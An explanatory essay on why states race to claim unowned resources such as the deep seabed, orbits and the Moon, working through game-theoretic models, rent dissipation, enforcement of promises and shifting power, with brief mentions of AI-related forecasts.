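# Racing to claim resources before rules exist: why fast technological change tempts states to defect

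## What it means to claim a resource before rules exist

A claim race is a contest in which rivals hurry to take an unowned resource because whoever takes it first keeps it. States have raced for land in this way, and today's candidates are the deep seabed, useful orbits around the Earth and the surface of the Moon. A state within reach of such a resource can show restraint, which means holding back from claiming while governments agree on rules, or it can defect, which means claiming anyway. (Defection need not involve a broken promise. A state that never promised anything and simply takes the resource has also defected.)

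States may race to claim a resource even when all of them would gain from agreed rules. Rivals build ships, outposts or rockets sooner than the resource justifies, and the cost can use up much of the resource's value, a loss that economists call rent dissipation. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why governments might race anyway. With no authority above states to make and enforce law, a state that cooperates alone may face disaster, even if everyone would benefit from cooperating together. Yet Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) notes that governments often bind themselves to deals that benefit all sides, with nobody to enforce them. The lack of a world government therefore cannot, on its own, explain why some contests end in rules and others in a scramble.

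Speed is one possible explanation. If a technology puts a resource within reach faster than governments can negotiate rules for it, someone may take it before those rules exist. The stakes are highest where the resource could confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse fear this outcome from a grab for resources in space in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

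### Four rules for things nobody owns

How much a state gains by hurrying depends on which rule decides ownership. Under first possession, which rewards only speed, an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes and holds it, like a seat on a train without reservations.

Effective occupation is a stricter standard. A territorial claim counts only if the claimant exercises real authority on the spot, so a state can no longer win territory by planting a flag and sailing home. Having to stay makes claiming harder, but it may also push states to occupy places they have no other use for.

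Non-appropriation means that no state may acquire sovereignty over an area. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United Nations (2002) reprinted in its collection of space treaties, applies this principle to the Moon. The first state to arrive can still use the best sites, just as the first family to reach a public park can picnic in the shade but cannot fence it off. Where using a resource is worth nearly as much as owning it, a ban on ownership removes only part of the reward for arriving first.

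The common heritage of mankind is the legal principle that a resource is held for all states and that anyone who exploits it must do so under an international regime. The owners of a block of flats do something similar with a shared roof. No household may rent it out for a phone mast on its own, so the owners' association signs the lease and divides the money. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* vests all rights to the deep seabed's resources in mankind as a whole, with an international Authority acting on its behalf. A mining company can own the minerals it brings up, but only under the Authority's rules.

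Before rules exist, governments have to guess which ones later negotiators will choose. A state that expects a future treaty to let states keep what they already hold has a reason to take a resource now. It may even attempt a fait accompli, taking the resource quickly and leaving the other side to accept the loss or escalate.

### The contest in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, can both reach a resource, and each must choose whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. If both show restraint, they settle on rules and get 3 each. If only one claims, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both claim, the race uses up most of the value and they get 1 each. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

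| Prisoner's dilemma | B shows restraint | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A claims | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by claiming the resource whether or not state B does. Claiming gives A a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B claims. The same is true for B, so both claim and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both talk even though each would get a light sentence if neither did.

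Now let a lone claim be worth only 2, perhaps because investors stay away from a mine whose title other governments reject.

| Stag hunt | B shows restraint | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A claims | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Rousseau's story, hunters surround a stag that will feed them all, and any one of them can ruin the hunt by running after a hare. Everyone now prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but A still risks getting 0 by holding back alone. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and claiming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if *p* is above one half.

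In the last version, a lone claimant again gets 5. If both states claim at the same time, they collide and both get 0. A state that yields to a lone claimant still gets 1.

| Chicken | B shows restraint | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A claims | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers speed straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Each does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Two states deciding whether to claim a resource face the same problem, with claiming as driving straight and holding back as swerving. Under the payoffs assumed here, state A should claim if it thinks the chance that state B will hold back is above one third.

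The right remedy depends on which game states are in, and a remedy for one game can make another worse. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a study of cooperation among learning software agents, distinguishes two motives for defection. Players in a stag hunt defect out of fear that the other will, while players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. By the same reasoning, only greed remains in chicken, since a state that expects its rival to claim does better to yield. Reassurance can therefore be enough in a stag hunt, through inspections, advance notice of launches, or anything else that raises *p* above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma reassurance does no good, because a state gains 2 by claiming if it is certain its rival will hold back and still gains 1 if it expects the rival to claim. Negotiators have to change the payoffs themselves, for example by penalising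 lone claims. In chicken, reassurance backfires, because the surer a state is that its rival will hold back, the better claiming looks.

Jervis put most weight on how much a state loses if it holds back while the other side takes. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. The stag hunt example supports this. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to one half, for example because latecomers are guaranteed a small share, A needs only a one in three chance of B's restraint to justify holding back, rather than one in two.

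Oye argued that states which expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because defecting now loses them cooperation later. In chicken, repetition can hurt cooperation, because a driver who never swerves gains a useful reputation. Oye counted a game as repeated only if one round leaves the payoffs of later rounds roughly unchanged. His example of a game that fails this condition was a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage. A claim that takes a resource permanently also fails it. For example, two states may negotiate over the Moon for decades, but only one can be the first to occupy each good landing site.

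Scholars disagree on which game fits best. The philosopher Brian Skyrms preferred the stag hunt to represent the social contract. For shared resources, *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) endorses the view that chicken is often the more natural model, because the worst outcome for all is when everyone grabs from a scarce stock at once. The paper's mathematical model covers many users drawing on one pool and does not include governments. It probably applies better to crowded orbits than to a crater that one state could hold alone.

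Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Oye heeded this warning and advised analysts who see conflict to consider Deadlock first, where at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. Suppose the state with the best rockets expects a payoff of 4 from an open race and 3 from shared rules. It has no interest in those rules and would race at any speed of technological change, though an outsider who watched the talks fail might well wrongly blame haste.

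Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and they can overlook an option. Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, ranked the outcomes much as a game theorist would. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never listed the option of neither side building, which would have saved the money.

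### Better off than whom?

First-mover advantage is what a state gains by acting first rather than waiting. People often use the phrase loosely to mean being ahead of a rival. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas reject that usage in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (2023), a report for the research organisation RAND on military uses of space. They ask "are we better off going first?", and the answer depends on what the rival would do while the state waited.

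Having a first-mover advantage is different from being ahead of a rival. A weak state that stakes a small claim today may still trail its rival badly and yet have a first-mover advantage, because it would have got nothing by waiting. A state with the only working lander may have no such advantage if nobody else can reach the site for twenty years, because it could wait ten years and still claim it. States preempt, meaning they act earlier than they otherwise would, because they fear a rival will act first.

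McClintock and colleagues add a second baseline from game theory, under which a player has a first-mover advantage if it gets more by visibly moving first than by moving without knowing the other's choice. The three games give different results on this test. In chicken, a state that visibly claims first gets 5, because its rival must then choose between yielding for 1 and colliding for 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival responds to a claim by claiming too, so the first mover gets 1, the same as it would have had anyway. In the stag hunt, the best first move is restraint, because a rival who sees it will also hold back to get 3 rather than 2.

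Holding back as an opening move is weak because a government that does so this year can still claim next year, whereas a base on the Moon stays where it is. Jervis observed that decision makers cannot bind themselves and their successors to one path, however sincerely they favour it now. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it.

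Going first can also be a mistake. McClintock and colleagues at RAND note that the second mover is sometimes better placed because it has seen what the first one did. First-mover advantages also fade. The United States revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, and Russia and China now have similar capabilities and partial countermeasures. The RAND analysis is about weapons, and a mineral deposit is harder to copy than an aircraft, but the point that advantages fade applies to any claim that a later treaty or a stronger neighbour could undo.

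### The argument in four links

The argument that fast technological change produces claim races is a chain, and each link could fail separately.

1. Technology makes the resource reachable. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, gives an example: over four decades the cost of lifting a kilogram into space fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. If this link holds, claims should bunch around the time when access becomes practical. Claims that governments made generations before anyone could use the resource, or long after everyone could, would count against it and suggest prestige or rivalry as the motive.

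2. The first taker can keep what it takes. Early claimants who lost their holdings to stronger latecomers, or to a treaty that shared everything out again, would count against this. So would latecomers who got just as much at lower cost.

3. Agreement takes longer than reaching the resource does. The time available is the coordination window, which runs from the moment governments recognise that a resource will become claimable to the first claim that is hard to reverse. If negotiators need ten years and the window lasts six, they fail however good their intentions. Rules that governments concluded inside a short window would count against the link, and 80,000 Hours offers a reason to expect some: states discount distant gains steeply, so they may give up far-off resources cheaply while nobody can reach them (though the profile concedes that practice may not bear this out). Talks that dragged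 on because one party wanted no rules would not support the link either. That is Deadlock, and more time would not have helped.

4. So states claim before the rules are ready. The telling observation against this would be a state that could reach the resource, could have kept it, had no rules to stop it, and held back anyway.

A race alone is therefore weak evidence that fast technological change tempts states to defect. If states had thirty years to negotiate and still raced to claim a resource, something other than speed caused the race. The argument holds only if races are more common when states have little time to negotiate than when they have plenty, among states that would gain from rules.

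Six kinds of evidence bear on the four links. Formal models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but the modeller chooses the payoffs. Experiments and simulated crises let researchers vary one condition at a time, but volunteers or software stand in for governments. Historical cases involve real states, but there are few of them and many causes operate at once. Statistical studies offer far more observations, but often of fishers and oil companies, which, unlike states, answer to a government. The claims now under way on the seabed, in orbit and on the Moon fit the argument most closely, but nobody yet knows how they will end. Forecasts about advanced AI concern events that have not happened, so there are no outcomes to check them against.

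## Theory: why rivals claim a resource earlier than is worthwhile

The economic theory of claim races began with inventions. In *Optimal timing of innovations*, Barzel (1968) argued that competition to be first can lead inventors to bring out an innovation too soon. Haddock applied the same reasoning to land in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. It fits any known resource that goes to whoever claims it first but is not yet worth claiming.

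### Each rival moves a little sooner

Haddock's example is an empty plot of land in the West, big enough for one farm, with a group of Eastern farmers watching it. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. In the West, their earnings would rise by 10 each year because the population is growing, reaching 200 in some future year *t*. The farmers as a group do best if the plot stays empty until year *t* and then one of them moves.

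First possession upsets this plan. If the farmers discount the future at 10% a year, the extra earnings from moving in year *t* are worth 1,100 on the day of the move. A farmer who goes one year sooner loses 10 in that first year and is still 990 ahead, which is much better than arriving in year *t* to find somebody else ploughing. The other farmers can do the same sum, so one of them goes two years early, for a gain of 880. Each further year takes off another 110. Ten years early, when the plot yields only 100 against 200 in the East, the gain is zero and nobody wants to go any sooner. The farmer who wins the plot is then no better off than those who stayed at home. (Experimenters have tested in the laboratory whether people really preempt one another like this.)

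A race happens only when conditions are changing. Haddock points out that if the Western plot had always yielded more than 200, someone would already be farming it, and if it always yielded less, nobody would ever go there.

Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, give a general formula for a resource whose yearly yield grows at a steady rate *g*, below the interest rate *r*, and which can be claimed for a one-off cost *C*. A claimant without rivals waits until the yearly yield equals the yearly interest on the cost, *rC*. Rivals claim the resource as soon as the present value of its future yields equals *C*, so the winner makes no net gain. This happens when the yearly yield is only (*r* − *g*)*C*. With interest at 5%, growth at 3% and a cost of 100, a lone claimant waits until the resource yields 5 a year, while rivals claim it when it yields 2.

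In these models the loser gets nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms deciding when to adopt a new technology, where coming second may still be profitable. They found that with two rivals, the threat of preemption makes first and second place equally valuable, though this does not hold in general for more than two. The first move shifts earlier only until leading is worth no more than following. If the runner-up is guaranteed a second-best site worth 20 after costs, nobody will pay more than 80 to be first at a site worth 100. A guaranteed share for latecomers, which made restraint safer in the stag hunt, therefore also delays the first claim.

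Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both rivals wait until the date that is best for them jointly. Neither gains by breaking away, so they need no treaty to hold them to it. A race is therefore not inevitable even where the first arrival keeps what it takes, because the outcome depends on how much more the first arrival gets than the second.

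Scholars disagree about how much races waste in practice. In *The Race for Property Rights*, Anderson and Hill (1990) studied homesteading, which let American settlers gain frontier land by occupying and working it. Lueck and Miceli list Anderson and Hill among those who criticise first possession for causing wasteful races, but also cite scholars who judged the waste minimal in homesteading, patents, mining and the broadcast spectrum.

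The law may explain some of the difference. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) models how legal rules can avoid the waste. One way, which Lueck and Miceli find in many areas of law, is to let people make valid claims with little investment, before many rivals are ready to race. By that reasoning, a rule that accepted a planted flag would waste less than one that required effective occupation, though it would also give everything to whoever already had ships.

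### What faster progress changes

For the seabed or the Moon, much of the change comes from the falling cost of getting there. The illustration below is not from these papers, and its numbers are invented. In it, a resource is worth *V* = 100 from the day someone claims it. Claiming it costs 1,000 today, and the cost falls at a rate of λ a year. The discount rate is *r* = 5%.

If a resource is worth *V* and the cost of claiming it, *C*, falls at a rate of λ per year, a sole claimant with discount rate *r* saves roughly λ*C* by waiting a year but loses roughly *r*(*V* − *C*) by delaying the profit. The best time to claim is when these are equal, which happens when the cost has fallen to *rV*/(*r* + λ). Racing rivals claim earlier, as soon as the cost falls to *V*. If *V* is 100, claiming at a cost of 101 would lose money, but a state that waited for the cost to fall to 99 could lose the profit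 of 1 to a rival that moved slightly sooner.

| Rate at which the cost falls (λ) | Racers claim | Best date | Present value lost by racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 46 | year 60 | 2.5 |
| 10% | year 23 | year 34 | 12 |
| 20% | year 11.5 | year 19.6 | 30 |
| 50% | year 4.6 | year 9.4 | 57 |

The rates compound continuously, so at λ = 50% the cost drops by about 39% over a year. Racers make no profit in any row, so the last column is the profit a sole claimant would have made.

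If the coordination window opens today, it lasts 46 years at the slowest rate and under five at the fastest. Negotiators who need ten years to agree would finish 36 years before the window closes at the slowest rate, but more than five years after it closes at the fastest.

The loss grows as the window shrinks. Part of that growth comes from discounting, since a loss in 46 years' time counts for little today. But the loss still grows when measured on the day of the race, from 25 when costs fall at the slowest rate to about 72 at the fastest, out of a resource worth 100. When costs are falling by 50% a year, the winner pays 100 for something that, within five years, would have cost 9.

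The race also happens in the top row, where progress is slow. Slow progress does not reduce the temptation to defect, and racers claim the resource 14 years early rather than 5. These models therefore do not support the idea that fast technological change creates the temptation. Fast change gives governments less time to remove it and increases the losses if they fail.

Faster technological change can also make the remedy harsher. Haddock suggests reducing what the winner keeps, either through a tax that takes the surplus or a title that expires, as a patent does. In the illustration, racers would wait for the best date if the winner could keep only *r*/(*r* + λ) of the resource's value. The winner would therefore give up half the value at λ = 5% and 91% at λ = 50%. A treaty that takes 91% of a mine's value from the state best placed to dig it will be hard to negotiate in four and a half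 years.

Haddock preferred that a government take title to the unclaimed resource and auction it when it becomes usable, much as the United States has done with minerals on its continental shelf. Bidders push the price up to the expected surplus, so nobody gains by starting early. Among states, however, there is nobody to hold the auction. Haddock observed in a footnote that countries would compete to take title, which makes titles themselves "a common-pool on a grander scale".

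First possession has one strong argument in its favour. Nobody can tax or auction a resource that nobody knows exists, but the hope of keeping it gives people a reason to search. Haddock imagined a fifteenth-century monarch who announced that all newly discovered lands would belong to the crown. Few people would have volunteered to look for them. But this argument applies only to unknown resources. Haddock thought first possession particularly wasteful for resources that people can define long before they can use them, and he included the Moon's surface among these.

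### Spending on speed

Rivals can also waste a resource's value by putting more money or effort into getting ahead of each other, even if no one claims it any earlier. In Haddock's example, students queue before dawn for free student tickets to a popular college football game, although queuing adds no seats.

A standard economic model of contests measures this waste by assuming that each rival's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each ends up spending 25. A rival that cut its spending to 15 would save 10, but its share of the prize would fall from 50 to 37.5. If it instead raised its spending to 35, it would pay 10 more and gain only about 8. Neither rival therefore has a reason to change, and together they spend 50, half the value of the prize.

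Both would prefer to spend 1 each and split the prize, which would leave each with 49 instead of 25. But if one rival spends only 1, the other can spend 9, take nine-tenths of the prize and keep 81 after expenses. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, except that each rival chooses how much to spend instead of making a yes-or-no choice.

With *N* equal rivals, total spending comes to (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, five rivals spend 16 each, or 80% of its value in total. The formula doesn't include the speed of technological change, so faster progress adds to this kind of waste only if it lets more rivals compete. Cheap rockets, for example, might turn a contest between two states into one among five.

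Early claiming and overspending do not necessarily harm the resource itself. The harm depends on whether claimants own what Lueck calls the stock or only the flow. A claimant who owns a whole herd of bison (the stock) has a reason to look after it. If hunters own only the animals they kill (the flow), each has a reason to shoot before the others do, and the herd shrinks. Fishing fleets and oil drillers have faced the same incentive. A landing site or a mine that one state can hold is like the herd with an owner, so most of the waste occurs before anyone owns it.

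### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies this reasoning to its most extreme case, the settlement of the galaxy. It models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards new stars, but most seeds die on the way. No one enforces property rights over empty stars, so the first seed to land keeps what it finds. Hanson thought it reasonable to assume no enforcement because settlers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to police.

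The argument requires only that colonists differ and that the process runs long enough for the fastest to reach the front. They need not be greedy, or even know that they are racing. Suppose that on average two of a colony's seeds survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could then leave a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new front. This continues until leaving any sooner would make their numbers shrink, which happens when an average of one seed per colony survives. Colonists at the front then still multiply enormously at each star, but almost all of that growth is lost on the way to the next.

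Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. Settlers put resources that support quick growth into the next launch and leave unused those that yield returns slowly, perhaps including most starlight, because they would fall behind if they stopped to develop them. Hanson wanted to explain how such a wave could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking empty.

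In two of the cases Hanson analysed, even colonists who want to stay at the front should wait to launch until growth at home has slowed, because a colony that is still growing fast can send more by waiting. He left out several things that might change the outcome, including coordination between colonies, slower waves of settlers with different aims, and technology that keeps improving.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) disputed the scale of the waste. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work in, whereas Sandberg's technologically mature civilisation can send probes over immense distances in few generations. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go, so he calculated that the energy for the highest practical speeds, though large, is very small compared with the resources within reach. Using more would make sense mainly for a group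 that was already at the speed limit and launched extra probes to improve its chances of winning. Even so, Sandberg warned that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste once settlers had moved too far apart to enforce anything.

Forethought has since restated Hanson's worry but calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear". Its researchers think much depends on whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch faster or more numerous probes. They propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI system able to enforce a short list of rules, including rules against racing. Hanson's model is weak evidence about states, because a government can change course in ways that a population under selection cannot. But it does show that a race can waste resources even when no participant has chosen to race.

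### Where the race loses force

Rivals with unequal costs waste less. Lueck and Miceli show that the claimant with lower costs needs to move only just before its nearest competitor would, and it keeps the value of its advantage. Suppose that state A faces the costs in the earlier illustration and state B's costs are always twice as high. At λ = 5%, B would not claim before year 60, which is A's best date anyway, so A loses nothing by racing. At λ = 50%, B would claim in year 6, so A has to claim then at a cost of 50, instead of waiting until year 9.4, when the cost would be 9. The present value of A's profit falls from 57 to 37. To ignore B at that pace, A would need costs one-eleventh of B's, though with technology moving so fast, that is a lead of less than five years.

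An advantage of this kind may not last. Lueck and Miceli note that if rivals can buy the technology that makes claiming cheap, they become equal again and the full waste returns, although some differences in talent and luck will probably survive. A rival also has no reason to enter if it knows it will lose. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that under some conditions even a tiny head start keeps others out. The result depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. Rapid and unpredictable technological change probably makes leapfrogging easier and so keeps more rivals in the race.

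Holding a claim can also cost money, since a base needs supplies and a distant garrison needs replacement troops. Lueck and Miceli observe that courts and police make it cheaper for an owner to keep property than it was to acquire it. A state with a disputed claim has much less of that help. Suppose holding the resource in the illustration costs 40 of its 100 in value. With costs falling at 50% a year, racers then claim after 5.6 years instead of 4.6, and the loss from racing falls from 57 to 32. The extra year helps negotiators but does not solve the problem.

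Early technology may also become obsolete so quickly that going first is a mistake. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini modelled two firms developing a product. In some of their equilibria, one firm enters early with a low-quality version while the other keeps improving the technology and eventually makes more profit, and no monopoly value is lost to racing. Sandberg found something similar for starships. A ship that leaves later arrives sooner if its greater speed saves more time than the delay adds. In one of his examples, the stronger group travels 200 light years in 240 years. A weaker group would take 361 years if it left at once, but only 214 if it first gathered resources nearby.

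The prospect of obsolescence does less to slow a race for resources when latecomers with better technology cannot displace the first claimant. A better product can win customers from a worse one, and a fast ship can overtake a slow one on the way. But a state that lands on the Moon with superior equipment gains little if the site it wanted already belongs to someone who came in a worse spacecraft. Under first possession, technology only has to be good enough to establish the claim. Obsolescence discourages early claims most where a claimant has to work the site to keep it, because a primitive mine may lose money for years.

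Rivals have much less reason to hurry when sites are plentiful. Lueck and Miceli give nineteenth-century whaling as a case in which open access may have done little harm, at least while whales were plentiful. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, which models two firms adding capacity in a growing market, finds no waste under a broad range of conditions. If the market's growth rate is almost as high as the interest rate, or if demand is very volatile, both firms invest together at the date that is best for society. Faster growth therefore does not always intensify a race, at least where both sides have room to expand.

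*The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* examines water rights in the western United States, where sites varied in quality and claimants did not know the best places to divert a river. Those who waited could learn from earlier claims but found fewer good sites left. According to the study, there is no basis for rent dissipation even in a rush to claim if searching revealed each site's characteristics, those characteristics stayed stable, and others recognised each claim. The last condition is the hardest for states to meet because their claims lack recognition before rules exist. If only a handful of sites are worth having, states will race for those even when there are enough ordinary ones to last for centuries.

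## Theory: why fast change makes agreements harder to keep

States that see a wasteful race coming can promise each other not to run it. No court will enforce the promise, so it lasts only while each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Fast change can make breaking it the better choice, either because retaliation would come too late to matter or because one side has become so much stronger that it no longer needs the deal.

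### Promises without a court

As Oye argued, repeated dealings can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod described two tournaments he ran in which strategies played the dilemma against each other repeatedly. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Successful strategies avoided conflict while the other player cooperated, but retaliated when that player defected.

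According to the folk theorem in game theory, if players care enough about the future, repeated interaction can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Restraint is one such outcome, so it can last. But there are many others, and endless mutual claiming is also stable, so the theorem does not show that restraint will last.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 per period if both show restraint and 1 if both claim, while a state that claims alone gets 5. Suppose a state breaks its promise and claims alone for *k* periods, after which both states claim forever. Let δ be the weight a state gives to a payoff one period away, relative to the same payoff today. Compared with continued restraint, the state gains 2 in each of the first *k* periods and loses 2 in every period after that. Restraint therefore holds only if states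 are patient enough that δ^*k* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

At δ = 0.95, restraint holds as long as the response to a breach takes no more than 13 periods. James Fearon (1998) derived a condition of the same form for agreements between states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. If a state could detect and answer a breach instantly, its rival would gain nothing by cheating.

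Fast change weakens restraint because the contest may end before retaliation begins to hurt. Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that the contest ends for good, perhaps because someone's technology makes the rest irrelevant. A payoff one period away is then worth only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the same payoff today, and the longest response time at which restraint still holds drops from 13 periods to 4.

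| Chance each period that the contest ends | Longest response time that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 periods |
| 5% | 6 periods |
| 10% | 4 periods |
| 20% | 2 periods |
| 50% | none |

These figures assume that the ending does not favour the state that broke its promise, which is optimistic for a claim race. If a state that is ahead when the contest ends instead wins a bonus of 50, and the contest has a 10% chance of ending each period, undetected cheating brings an extra 4.75 per period on average. Restraint then holds only if the other side responds within one period. If the bonus exceeds about 103, restraint fails even with that response time. Such a bonus is about five times what continued restraint is worth to each side, but a decisive strategic advantage might be worth that much.

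At the extreme, as in Oye's example of a surprise attack, repetition does not help at all. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagined two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation deters neither, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. States in a claim race are usually better placed, because a government that has lost the best site on the Moon can still retaliate over trade or fishing rights if it has enough other dealings with the state that took the site.

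Fearon showed that lopsided agreements are also harder to keep, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose. If a treaty gives the leader 4 and the laggard 2, instead of 3 each, the laggard keeps its promise only if δ^*k* is at least 0.75. At δ = 0.95, *k* can then be at most 5 periods, instead of 13. Adding a 10% chance each period that the game ends lowers the limit to one.

Few of these failures would show up as broken treaties because, as Fearon pointed out, governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. Fast change may therefore lead to half-hearted talks that an outsider could easily mistake for Deadlock.

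### When one side is gaining on the other

Restraint can also fail when there is no cheating to detect. Fearon, and Robert Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), studied rivals who know each other's strength and aims perfectly but still cannot make a deal because one is about to grow stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a resource worth 1 in each of two periods. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 in the fighting, and the winner takes the resource for good. State A would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.4 in the next period, because state B is catching up.

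If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole resource, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period B is stronger and needs to offer only what A would get by fighting then, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Waiting gives A at most 1.3, so A fights.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 0.8 in each period to a war. A would end up with 1.6 instead of 1.5, and B with 0.4 instead of 0.3. But B cannot credibly promise to keep the deal, because in the second period it could get 0.5 by fighting and would not settle for the agreed 0.2. Fearon stressed that the declining state in such cases attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack.

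If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, waiting can give it 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so it has no reason to fight. At 0.6, A is indifferent between war and peace, and below that it prefers war. These figures assume, as Fearon does, that the rising state makes the later demand. If A made that demand instead, it would be indifferent at 0.4, where waiting would give it 1.5.

Powell found a general condition behind several models of this kind. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next exceeds the surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting. In his model of a single shift between very patient states, a war that destroys a tenth of the resource's value becomes unavoidable once the shift exceeds about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a third of the value, the states can tolerate a shift of up to 50 points.

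A round here is a stretch of time in which one side can compensate the other, so meeting more often does not help. Suppose A and B also meet halfway through the first period, when A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.6. By then A can have received at most 0.5, and a fight over the remaining 1.5 is worth 0.8 to it, so the total is still 1.3.

A longer future helps sustain restraint between equals, but Tingley observed that it can make restraint harder to sustain when power is shifting. If A's chance of winning falls by only 0.1 a period but the dispute lasts four periods, fighting at once gives A a payoff of 3.1, while waiting gives it at most 3.0. With two periods to go, the same decline gave A no reason to fight at once.

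Powell showed that an advantage to striking first works through the same mechanism. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so talking shifts the odds in the rival's favour. Conceding territory can also shift the odds if holding it makes a state stronger. Fearon argued that states can avoid war over such land if they can trade it in slices that each change the military balance only slightly. War becomes a risk when one small concession changes the balance a great deal, as the loss of a mountain pass might. On the Moon, a refuelling base that put many other sites within reach could have the same effect.

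The July crisis of 1914 shows both the force of this argument and its limits. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but Fearon thought the promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He also thought the fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war without being enough to cause it, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. (Political scientists have since looked for the effect in data on wars and in laboratory games.)

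### Leaders who take and laggards who block

In a claim race, taking the resource is the equivalent of fighting. A state with the only working landers may expect rivals to copy them within a few years. It is then in state A's position, and its best time to take the resource is while its lead lasts. A laggard that expects the leader to pull further ahead is also in state A's position, because its power to block the leader by force, sabotage or diplomatic pressure will never be greater. Fast change increases the temptation to act early in both cases, because the temptation grows with the size of the expected shift in power, whichever state it favours. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

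Claiming unowned resources may destroy much less value than war, which makes agreements more fragile under Powell's condition. If a claim destroys 2% of a resource's value, a shift in power of just over 2 percentage points is enough to break a deal. If a scramble would destroy half the value, no shift is large enough to break it. Races between equals waste the most, so equal rivals have a stronger reason to keep a deal than a clear leader does.

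A rising state can sometimes save the deal by limiting its own rise. In the two-period example, suppose B holds back its growth so that A's chance of winning falls only to 0.7. B can then keep the peace by giving A 0.9 in the first period and 0.6 in the second. B keeps 0.5, more than the 0.3 it would expect from a war. Fearon saw this logic in the European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A spacefaring state might share its launch technology for the same reason, though few governments would share rockets that could also carry weapons.

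### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

If a shift in power ruins agreements, governments might do better to negotiate before they know which side it will favor, because a side that has already won has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend this to the United States and China, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

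The argument works best if each extra unit of a resource is worth less to a state than the one before. The illustration below assumes that without a deal, one side wins the whole resource. It also assumes that the resource's value to a state grows with the square root of the state's share, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole.

| Leader's chance of winning everything | Leader's share in deals that both sides prefer |
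|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 70% | 49% to 91% |
| 90% | 81% to 99% |
| 100% | no such deal |

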